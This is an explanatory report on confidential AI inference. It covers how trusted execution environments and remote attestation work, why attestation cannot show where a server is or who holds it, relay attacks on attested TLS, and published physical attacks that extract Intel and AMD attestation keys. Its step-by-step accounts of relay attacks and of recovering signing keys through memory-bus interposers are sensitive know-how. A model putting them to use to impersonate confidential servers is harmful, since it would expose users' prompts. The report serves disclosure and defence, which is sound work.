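# Where is the server, and who holds it? Verifying the hardware behind confidential AI inference in the cloud

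## What is confidential AI inference, and what does a client check?

Inference means running a trained AI model on someone's input, as when a chatbot answers a question. In confidential AI inference, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts running software and its data so that the machine's other software cannot read them. This is meant to prevent both the company offering the service and the company housing the servers from reading what users type. A user's device first asks the server for a signed report on the software running there, and sends the prompt only if the report passes its check.

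Apple, Google and Meta run services of this kind, according to the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing one with a small group of customers, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Some smaller companies, including Phala and NEAR AI, make confidential inference their selling point.

### Why a promise is not enough

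Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server and in storage, but not while the model is processing it, because the model computes on the words themselves and the machine has to hold them in readable form. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but their overheads remain impractical for large language models, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving such models privately. So on an ordinary server, the administrators can read the prompt while the model processes it.

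Companies mostly answer this worry with a policy. The strictest common one is Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which a provider "will not store your data for any period of time", according to *Zero Data Retention* by OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many companies that run models. OpenAI calls its version a "clear promise" to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), but it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to a footnote in its *our commitment to zero data retention*. A company can also change its terms. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which it considers essential for catching attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

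The more serious problem is that a customer cannot tell whether the company kept its promise, because the answer is the same whether or not the company saved a copy of the question.

In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos found a partial way around this. From July to November its researchers sent close to two million prompts to widely used AI services and planted bait in each: unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that none of the three knew of the break-in until Dragos told them. In the largest breach the attackers took every request Dragos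 sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the keys within hours.

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the researchers had flagged some of these providers and that the company cut further endpoints as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

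The policies failed in two ways here. In some cases thieves got in, and the provider's good intentions made no difference. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", wrote Moore, Dragos's chief research officer. In other cases the provider's own systems caused the failure. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the affair, reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring copied web links out of some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and automatically visited some of those links. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders apart from these visits.

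This kind of bait catches only people who use the planted keys. Someone who copied only the prompts would have gone unnoticed, so Dragos's three breaches are a minimum. Bait also reveals a leak only after it has happened, whereas confidential inference is meant to let the customer check beforehand.

### Who controls what

The *client* is the user's device or program. It decides what to send and whether to send anything, so it has to make its check before sending the prompt. The *service provider* is the company that offers the AI service. It chooses the model and assembles the software that handles the prompt. The *cloud operator* owns and maintains the servers. It also runs the building, power supply, network and usually the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. One company can be both service provider and cloud operator, but small AI companies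 typically rent servers from a cloud operator.

Another party is the *chip maker*, which is Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. The chip maker designs the protection, provides each chip with secret keys and issues the certificates that authenticate those keys. The client accepts the chip maker's signature without further proof. A party or component trusted in this way is called a *root of trust*.

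Like its users, a service provider that rents its servers needs protection from cloud staff, who could otherwise inspect or copy its model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) presents protecting customers' data and protecting the model as a single problem, with TEEs as the solution to both.

A request sent through a reseller like OpenRouter often passes through more than one intermediary, and on an ordinary service each of them sees the whole prompt and reply. With confidential inference, an intermediary should see only encrypted data, provided the encryption runs all the way from the client into the TEE.

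### How the hardware keeps others out

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by letting the cloud operator run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, as a *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the two mechanisms in Intel's version. The processor encrypts the confidential VM's memory with a key that it derives from secrets inside the hardware, and a protected module between the hypervisor and the confidential VM handles the sensitive operations. The hypervisor still decides when the confidential VM runs and can shut it down, but if it reads the memory, it gets scrambled data.

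Encryption alone would not tell a distant client that any of this is happening. For that the processor needs a way to describe its own state, and the basic tool is the *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of software or settings. A hash is a short string computed from some data, such that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different string. TDX keeps one measurement of the confidential VM's initial contents and four registers for whatever loads afterwards. Software cannot overwrite those registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

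new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the new component)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded, and a malicious program cannot erase the trace of its own loading.

The same rule comes from an older device, the *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security chip that records what a machine started up with and signs the record. Its maker gives it a permanent key pair, from which the chip derives further keys for signing. A virtual machine has no such chip to itself, so it gets a *vTPM*, which performs the same function in software. Whoever controls the hypervisor can usually undermine a vTPM, although some newer designs avoid this by running it inside the confidential VM. The certificate behind a TPM need not come from Intel or AMD. A cloud operator can issue one, so TPMs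 matter again when a client wants to know whose machine it is talking to.

The client can rely on the measurements only if they come with a signature it can trust. On an Intel machine, a small protected program signed by Intel generates an *attestation key*, the secret key that signs reports about confidential VMs. A second Intel program certifies that key with another key, which it derives from secrets in the processor and the version of the processor's security-critical software. Intel issues a certificate for this second key. The client can then follow the signatures from the report to the attestation key, then to the individual processor, and finally to Intel. The signed report is called a *quote*, and the process of signing and checking it is called *attestation*.

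So far this covers only the main processor, but most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, which have their own memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU and blocks the host's software from accessing the GPU's memory. The GPU signs a separate report on its settings and firmware (the low-level software built into it), using a key certified by NVIDIA rather than Intel or AMD. A client can check this report itself. More often, software inside the confidential VM checks the GPU before sending it any data, and the client relies on that software because its measurement is in the quote. If nobody checks the GPU, even a valid quote from the main processor is little evidence of where the prompt goes.

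### One request, from connection to answer

Products differ in the details, but a request to an Intel-based service goes roughly like this.

1. The client opens an encrypted connection. The key at the far end has to belong to the confidential VM. If it belonged to some server in front of it, that server could read everything.
2. The client sends a fresh random value, or nonce. Without one, a server could replay an old quote from a time when it was running honest software.
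3. The confidential VM requests a quote. It fills a 64-byte field with data of its own choosing, normally derived from the nonce and the connection's public key, and the machine signs this field together with the measurements. Phala's *Private Inference* describes such a link between the connection key and the TDX quote.
4. The client checks the signatures back to Intel. It also checks that the processor has current security updates and that debugging, which would open the memory to the host, is off. It, or the software it has just verified, checks the GPU's report as well.
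5. The client compares the measurements with values that the service provider has published. Where the source code is public and builds to exactly the same bytes each time, anyone can confirm that a published value matches the code.
6. If everything matches, the client sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the confidential VM can read it. Software inside decrypts it, passes it to the model and encrypts the answer for the return trip.

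The last step is easy to get wrong. In a design that the AI service Venice used, the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an insider could have swapped in another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

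Comparing measurements has a weakness too. A service provider could publish a clean version for everyone and quietly approve a second version for one target, whose client would still find a match. The remedy is a *transparency log*, a record that anyone can read and nobody can silently change. The provider enters every version it approves, and the client refuses any version missing from the log. The provider can still run a doctored version, but only by leaving lasting public evidence of it. Someone has to check that evidence, and so far mostly volunteers have done so.

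### What the chip makers leave out

Every security product has a threat model, a statement of which attackers it is meant to stop. Intel and AMD assume an attacker who controls all the host's software, including the operating system and the hypervisor. They also cover passive physical attacks, so a thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere gets encrypted data. These protections are good but imperfect. Rezabek and colleagues point to research in which a malicious hypervisor still extracted secrets from a confidential VM.

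Both companies' security advisories, however, put active tampering with the hardware out of scope. The main example is an *interposer*, a device placed between the processor and its memory to record or alter the traffic. Researchers have built working interposers for under $1,000.

The rest of this report keeps three questions separate: which code is running, which machine it runs on, and who has custody of that machine. *Custody* means physical control, the ability to open a machine, move it or attach equipment to it.

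Attestation was designed to show a client which code is running, and it does this fairly well, but that code may still have flaws. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that NEAR AI uses to serve models inside its TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that for a time the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The flaw was in the published, measured software, so a matching measurement did not protect clients. According to Miller, an outside reviewer had noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, but had missed the two further steps that the attacker used.

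Phala sells only TEE-based inference, yet according to Miller it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly, which seems right. This gives clients a reason to do the check themselves rather than accept the word "confidential" on a product page as proof.

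A TDX quote contains an identifier unique to the processor, so a client that keeps records can recognise a chip it has dealt with before. But the identifier alone doesn't show where the chip is, whether in a guarded data centre or on somebody's workbench.

A standard quote contains nothing about custody. The service provider knows where its servers are, but Rezabek and colleagues observe that its customers have no cryptographic way to confirm this. Yet the chip makers' threat model depends on custody, because it leaves out active tampering, and that omission is safe only if whoever holds the machine will not tamper with it.

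## Why can attestation not show where a server is?

Attestation lets the owners of a workload in a public cloud verify its initial state, according to Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025). The fields of a quote reflect that purpose, and none of them records the server's address, its country or who can open the machine.

### What a quote contains

Intel and AMD use different names for much the same things.

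| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the protection itself | TEE_TCB_SVN and MRSEAM (version and hash of Intel's protected module) | CURRENT_TCB and related fields (firmware versions) |
| Settings, including whether debugging is on | TDATTRIBUTES | POLICY |
| Hash of the VM's initial contents | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| Hashes of what loads afterwards | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None; a vTPM can do this job |
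| Labels chosen when the VM starts | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA, FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID |
| 64 bytes that the VM fills in itself | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA |
| Identifier of the chip | PPID | CHIP_ID |

Both formats have a few more fields, such as the version of the format, but these don't describe the machine's surroundings either.

In Intel's quote, RTMR0 by convention covers the virtual firmware's settings, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the operating system as it loads, and RTMR3 is free for applications. The certificate that Intel issues for the processor contains the PPID (Platform Provisioning ID) and is normally sent with the quote.

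Despite its name, MROWNER labels the owner of the confidential VM, not of the machine. The hypervisor passes this label to the processor when it creates the VM, and Intel does not check it. A bank could put a hash of its name there, but an impostor could use the same hash.

AMD's report differs mainly in the key that signs it. The chip's security processor signs with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from the firmware version and secrets unique to the chip. The key is therefore specific to one chip and changes with each firmware update. The report's CHIP_ID field stays the same across updates, but a cloud operator can configure the firmware to leave it blank.

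AMD also issues some cloud companies their own key, the VLEK, for their machines to use instead. Its certificate identifies the company, which is the closest either format comes to naming an owner. The certificate doesn't show which building the machine is in or who has had access to it since AMD issued the key.

### From a chip to a place

A chip identifier, like the serial number on a bicycle frame, distinguishes one chip from all others but does not show where it is. To link the identifier to a location, someone the client trusts has to have seen the chip in a particular building and has to notice if it leaves.

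Chip makers are poorly placed to confirm where a server is. Intel can confirm that it made a processor, but the processor may then pass through a server manufacturer, a cloud operator and a second-hand dealer, and its keys work the same whoever holds it. Participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have raised the same problem. According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, one of their main questions is how a client is supposed to obtain the legitimate CHIP_IDs and PIIDs (a PIID is Intel's identifier for a whole platform).

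Without such a list, a client can still refuse chips known to be compromised. But if it accepts every other genuine chip, an attacker needs only one that nobody has flagged.

The chip also cannot determine its own position. It has no instrument for that, so it would have to rely on outside equipment, which the holder of the machine controls. An IP address is weak evidence because the holder can tunnel traffic through another city. A satellite receiver attached to the server is not much better, since the holder can feed it imitation signals or replace it with a device that outputs any coordinates.

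If the measured software reads those coordinates and writes them into the 64-byte field, the processor's signature on the result is genuine, but it shows only that the software received the coordinates. Signal delay, which a later section covers, is harder to fake because nothing travels faster than light.

### Is the attested machine the one on the line?

Before the client can check where the attested machine is, it must confirm that it is connected to that machine. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, is the standard way to encrypt a connection. In its opening exchange, the *handshake*, each side sends a public value and keeps a matching secret. Both sides can then compute a shared secret, usually written g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. From it they derive handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake, and then application keys, which encrypt the prompt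 and the answer. The server also presents a certificate and signs the exchange so that the client can check the server's name.

Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that that check establishes trust in a network name but gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind it. *Attested TLS* adds a quote to the connection. Most of the designs in dispute send the quote during the handshake and tie it to the connection by putting a binding value in the 64-byte field.

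Some designs dropped the ordinary certificate. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a. Both send the quote in place of the certificate, and the server signs the handshake with a short-lived, or *ephemeral*, key. The client learns that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right software, but not that it has reached the server it asked for.

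This makes a *diversion attack* possible. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of "any machine in the world". That attacker can redirect a connection meant for a particular company's server to the compromised machine. The next section explains how people extract such keys. The obvious fix is to keep the ordinary certificate check as well as the quote.

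A *relay attack* works even with that repair. The attacker needs only the ephemeral private key of an honest confidential VM, not an attestation key.

1. The client tries to connect to the honest VM, and the attacker, sitting on the network between them, answers instead.
2. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the honest VM, which returns a fresh and genuine quote. The quote contains the nonce and the public half of the VM's ephemeral key.
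3. The attacker carries out the key exchange with the client itself, passes on the quote and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client finds a valid quote, a fresh nonce and a matching signature, and it encrypts its prompt with keys that the attacker holds.

By keeping a second connection open to the honest VM, the attacker can forward the prompt and return a normal answer. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on linking TEEs to organisations, notes that the attacker can then read both connections unnoticed. The weakness is that the quote vouches for a signing key, while a different secret encrypts the prompt. (Another kind of relay pairs one machine's TPM evidence with another's TEE evidence, and it belongs with the question of who owns a server.)

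### What the formal analysis found

Sardar's group tested these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the whole network. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so any attack it finds exploits a flaw in the protocol's design. The group modelled seven choices of binding value and tested each against three levels of binding: to the shared secret, to the handshake keys and to the application keys. A design that reaches one level also reaches the levels before it. Only binding to the application keys would assure the client that the attested machine holds the keys that encrypt the prompt.

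The systems examined include Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp; Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI, two products for running software in confidential VMs; and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both ends derive from the connection's secrets before the handshake finishes.

| Binding value in the quote | Used in | Highest level reached |
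|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No named system | None |
| Early exporter | No named system | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No named system | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named system | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, the consortium's prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
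| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier IETF draft | Shared secret |
| The researchers' own proposal | – | Handshake keys |

No design bound to the application keys, and Sardar and colleagues think that attestation during the handshake may be unable to do so on its own. In March 2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that all seven designs failed to bind even to the shared secret, but according to the August version, the three with an early exporter do bind to it.

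How serious this is depends on how an attacker would get the ephemeral key. Software inside the confidential VM generates it, so a bug there or poor random numbers could expose it without anyone touching the machine. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They acknowledge that this does not show that any particular attested TLS product is broken.

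The attack is less serious than it first sounds, because someone who can steal a key from inside a confidential VM may well be able to read prompts there too. But leaking one short key once is easier than watching memory continuously, and the thief can then impersonate the VM from another machine for as long as the VM keeps using that key. Ordinary TLS has the same weakness when a server's private key leaks. Sardar objects that attestation was supposed to improve on this, but here it gives "a false sense of security".

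### The scores and the vendors' replies

The researchers told a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and the attack requires the stolen ephemeral key. An assessment from the same month in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no known exploitation and rates the attack as impossible to automate, but its technical impact as total.

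Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because two physical attacks on their list, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, have no score. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models, so a missing score is not evidence that they are harmless. The draft also counts 14 published vulnerability entries against attestation during the handshake. Seven concern one company, Privasys, and two others are the American and European catalogue entries for the flaw that Cocos AI had already announced in its own advisory.

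The vendors have mostly conceded the point. *TLS and TEEs*, by the Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes their design, its limitations and the way forward. Privasys issued its first advisories on 3 September 2026, and the next day it replaced attestation during the handshake with attestation after it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its prototype in July.

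Edgeless Systems' position is less clear. The company published an advisory in July and a critical one in August, and Sardar's group still counted Contrast as vulnerable in early September. The title of OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), from 27 September, implies that version 1.16.0 fixes at least the flaw it describes.

Meta changed its binding value from the TLS nonce alone to an attestation nonce combined with the server's public key. This is an improvement, because a nonce alone does not tie a quote to any key, and *TEE Anchor* classes such designs as weak. But Contrast and Cocos AI use the same combination, and it still fails if the ephemeral key leaks. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system thoroughly but missed the relay attack; Sardar reports that the review used no formal methods. Meta's earlier design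 also had a fault in how it kept quotes fresh, which the section on WhatsApp covers.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers recommend that developers move attestation to just after the handshake. By then both ends hold the final secrets of the connection and can compute from them a value E that is unique to it. In outline, the confidential VM requests a quote with

report data = H(nonce ‖ E)

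and the client compares it with a value computed from its own copy of E.

A relay involves two connections. The client shares E₁ with the attacker, and the attacker shares E₂ with the honest VM. The VM puts E₂ into its quote, but the client expects E₁, so the check fails. The stolen ephemeral key no longer helps, because the attacker cannot make the honest VM produce a quote for a connection that the VM is not part of. The check relies on the VM's software to fill in this field of the quote correctly, since AMD's firmware, for instance, signs the field without interpreting it. The client can check that software because the measurement covers it.

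A draft before the IETF sends the quote through Exported Authenticators, an existing method for proving identity over a TLS connection that is already open. Sardar's group believes this kind of design can bind a quote to the application keys, but there is no published proof yet. Sardar also co-wrote the draft and so has a stake in the outcome. The evidence for the attacks is stronger. The models are public, other IETF participants have reproduced the results, and the research conference ESORICS accepted the paper after peer review.

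Attesting later creates a new risk, because an application can use the connection before the check is complete. Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this at a meeting in November 2025, according to IETF's *SEAT* minutes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a method called TLSLatch. The client starts the handshake normally but holds back its last handshake message and all application data. Meanwhile, the server attests that its half of the key exchange came from inside the protected environment. If the check succeeds, the client releases the data. Otherwise, it drops it.

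The IETF has not settled the matter. The charter of SEAT, its working group on attested connections, forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to the way TLS derives its keys, and calls for formal analysis alongside the writing of the standard. By March 2026 the group's chairs had ruled the first proposal for attestation during the handshake out of scope, according to their IETF slides. *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, by Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, brought the proposal within the charter, partly by separating the binding value from TLS's key derivation.

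That change seems to have caused a new problem. Sardar and colleagues object that the binding value now contains no shared secret, so the design still permits relays. The proposal has also gained a second round of attestation after the handshake, which may stop relays, but the critics then see no reason to keep the first round. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), a July revision, continued the approach, while an older handshake design was withdrawn that month.

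IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes from March record that 7 participants had read the latest draft on handshake attestation and 19 had not. The critique by Sardar's group, which had reached its 28th revision by September, is an individual working draft, not an IETF standard or a ruling by the working group.

### Is the flaw fundamental?

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of a report in The Register, traced the problem to a focus on software integrity "rather than server location". Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replied that the researchers had broken a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has an interest in saying so because it sells confidential-computing software, but it is right about the relay attack. The attack works because designers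 bound the quote to the wrong secret, and a better protocol can fix this.

SC Media's remark about location describes a real but separate limit, which would remain even if a protocol bound the quote perfectly to the application keys. Suppose a server passes every check in a guarded data centre, and someone then carries it to a workshop and plugs it in again. The chip, its certificate and the software are unchanged, so the client's checks give the same result. The client can be certain which chip it is connected to without knowing where that chip is or who has physical access to it.

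The better protocol also fails against an attacker who has extracted an attestation key rather than an ephemeral one. This attacker does not need an honest VM, because they can compute E₁ for their own connection to the client, write it into a false quote with the expected measurements, and sign it. The quote is then correctly bound to the connection, even though the measurements it reports are false. The key can come from any chip the attacker has physically held, so custody matters even when the protocol is sound.

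*TEE Anchor* instead argues that if a client could confirm that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises rule out physical attacks, a diversion to a tampered machine would fail. It expects the same proof to stop relays. The argument is convincing for diversion, but it holds for relays only if physical access is the attacker's only way to get the ephemeral key. A software bug or bad random numbers could expose that key even where physical attacks are impossible. A client therefore needs both the better protocol and some evidence of who holds the machine, and that evidence has to come from someone other than the chip maker.

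## What can someone with physical access to a server do?

From 2021 to 2025, university researchers published five attacks on TEEs that begin with physical tampering. The earliest targeted the security processor inside AMD's chips. The other four targeted the link between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Tested on | Equipment | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching (2021) | AMD Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server chips | About $42 | AMD's attestation keys |
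| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Forged AMD reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | $50 | An Intel signing key; bypass of AMD attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys |

SGX (Software Guard Extensions) is Intel's older kind of TEE, which protects part of one program rather than a whole virtual machine. A service that uses only TDX still depends on SGX, because the Intel programs that sign TDX quotes run inside it. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

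### Why server memory encryption leaks

The processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Current server chips do this with AES, the standard cipher, in a mode that also takes in the memory address:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Because the encryption uses the address, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the formula includes nothing that changes with each write. As *TEE Anchor* explains, identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. Cryptographers call such encryption *deterministic*.

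Suppose a program stores a value that is always 0 or 1 at a fixed address. Someone watching the memory traffic sees the ciphertexts A, A, B, A. They can't decrypt A or B, but they know when the value changed and changed back. If they also know that the value starts at 0, they can read every later value. With more possible values, they need a longer list matching ciphertexts to values, which Intel (2025) calls a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary".

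This works better on secret keys than on ordinary text, because programs process keys in small pieces, while text has far too many possible values for a dictionary to cover. Intel and AMD both sign with ECDSA, in which the signer picks a new random number k for each signature. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) shows how k leaks. The signing program first writes a table with one entry for every value that a piece of k can take, which means 16 entries if the pieces are four bits long. It then fetches the matching entry for each piece. An observer who recorded the ciphertexts as the program filled the table can recognise which entries it fetches later, and so recover k piece by piece.

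Knowing k is enough to get the key itself. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is the hash of the signed message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n. Chuang's team needed to observe only one signing operation. Programmers have long written "constant-time" code, whose timing and memory addresses don't depend on the secret, to defeat observers of other kinds. It doesn't help here, because the observer is comparing the data.

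Intel's older version of SGX, on personal computers, offered stronger protection. It mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so an observer could not build a dictionary. It also detected data that had been altered or replaced with an older copy. These protections required extra storage and extra work on every memory access, and the protected area was small. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A confidential VM of any useful size needs far more than 512 MB. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons.

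### Voltage glitching

The security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports also manages the memory encryption keys. When it starts, it checks that its firmware comes from AMD. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes how a Berlin team lowered the chip's supply voltage for an instant during that check. Most attempts failed, so the equipment restarted the machine and tried again until the processor accepted the team's firmware as AMD's. The average wait ranged from 13.5 minutes on the oldest chip to 46.5 minutes on the newest.

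The team tested one chip from each generation that then supported AMD's confidential VMs. The attack required a controller costing about $30, a programming device costing about $12, and access to the motherboard. Preparing the newest system took under four hours.

An attacker who has altered the AMD firmware on a machine can decrypt the memory of the confidential VMs running there. The team did this on a Zen 2 system. The client's check still succeeds because the VM's measurement covers the VM's own contents and not AMD's firmware. The attacker must either tamper with the machine that hosts the victim's VM or move the VM to a machine they have already prepared.

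The team also extracted the secrets from which the chips derive their attestation keys, and this is the more serious result. AMD had designed the VCEK, its newer attestation key, so that a firmware update would make a stolen key useless. The design is a chain of hashes. Simplified to a single version number v between 0 and 255, it is

secret(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to secret(255)

Someone who steals the secret for version 10 can hash it to get the secret for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. The Berlin team obtained the start of the chain on the Zen 3 chip, so it could compute the key for every version, including those AMD had not yet released, which means no firmware update can repair that chip.

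Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that remote attestation must be considered broken on all three generations. Their experiments did not cover later chips. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the same root secret on Zen 3 with software alone, without the soldering that the earlier attack required.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

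Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. In 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham altered that information so that a module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used fake addresses that led to the same physical locations as genuine ones, an effect called *aliasing*. "You suddenly have two 'places' that go to the same location", David Oswald, one of the researchers, says in The Record's *BadRAM*.

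AMD's protection tracks which software may use which address, so a hypervisor blocked from a confidential VM's memory at one address could reach it through the other. It would see only ciphertext, but it could copy the ciphertext and put it back later. Deterministic encryption doesn't record which version is the latest, so the processor would decrypt the old data without detecting the replacement.

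The equipment for BadRAM cost $10, according to SecurityWeek, and the attacker needed access to the chip that reports the memory module's size. Wilke (2025), a doctoral dissertation by one of the researchers, reports that BadRAM could forge SEV-SNP attestation reports, while Intel's SGX and TDX already had countermeasures. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability, perhaps partly because BadRAM doesn't always require physical access, since some manufacturers leave the chip open to changes by software. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates its severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. Intel and AMD then added a check for aliases when the machine starts.

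The Leuven and Birmingham researchers soon defeated that fix with Battering RAM, an interposer that passes the startup check and creates its aliases only afterwards. KU Leuven puts its cost at under 50 euros. On Intel machines, it let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will, according to Intel. According to the conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they also extracted an SGX provisioning key, which Intel uses to establish that a platform is genuine, and completely bypassed attestation on an up-to-date SEV-SNP system.

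Battering RAM works only with DDR4, and the researchers used it against SGX and SEV-SNP, not TDX. SecurityWeek reports that brief access is enough to install the circuit board it requires, so the attacker could be a technician, a supplier or the police. Someone who opens the case and looks closely at the memory should be able to find the extra board, so KU Leuven's statement that the attack leaves no trace can be true only of what software can detect.

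### WireTap and TEE.fail

Unlike Battering RAM, WireTap reads memory traffic without interfering with it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a passive DDR4 interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The key lets anyone "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Like Battering RAM, WireTap was limited to an older generation of Intel servers, the third-generation Xeon, so an operator with newer machines could still hope to be safe.

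TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by largely the same team, showed that the method also works on DDR5, testing it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, had already listened to the memory bus to learn which addresses a protected program was visiting. Chuang's team, citing that work, puts the equipment cost at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues carried out their attack for under $1,000 with old second-hand test equipment, and they think a hobbyist could do the same.

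Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the machine's operating system. The equipment can read only a small part of the memory, so the operating system has to place the data the attacker wants there. Schneier (2025) also notes this requirement in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. This requirement would stop an intruder with only a few minutes in the server room, but not a cloud operator, who already controls the host's software.

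On the Intel machine, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), the Intel-certified key that vouches for the machine's attestation keys. With the PCK, they could create their own attestation keys and certify them as if Intel's software had generated them. The machine had all current security updates, and Intel's system rated it "UpToDate", the best status available.

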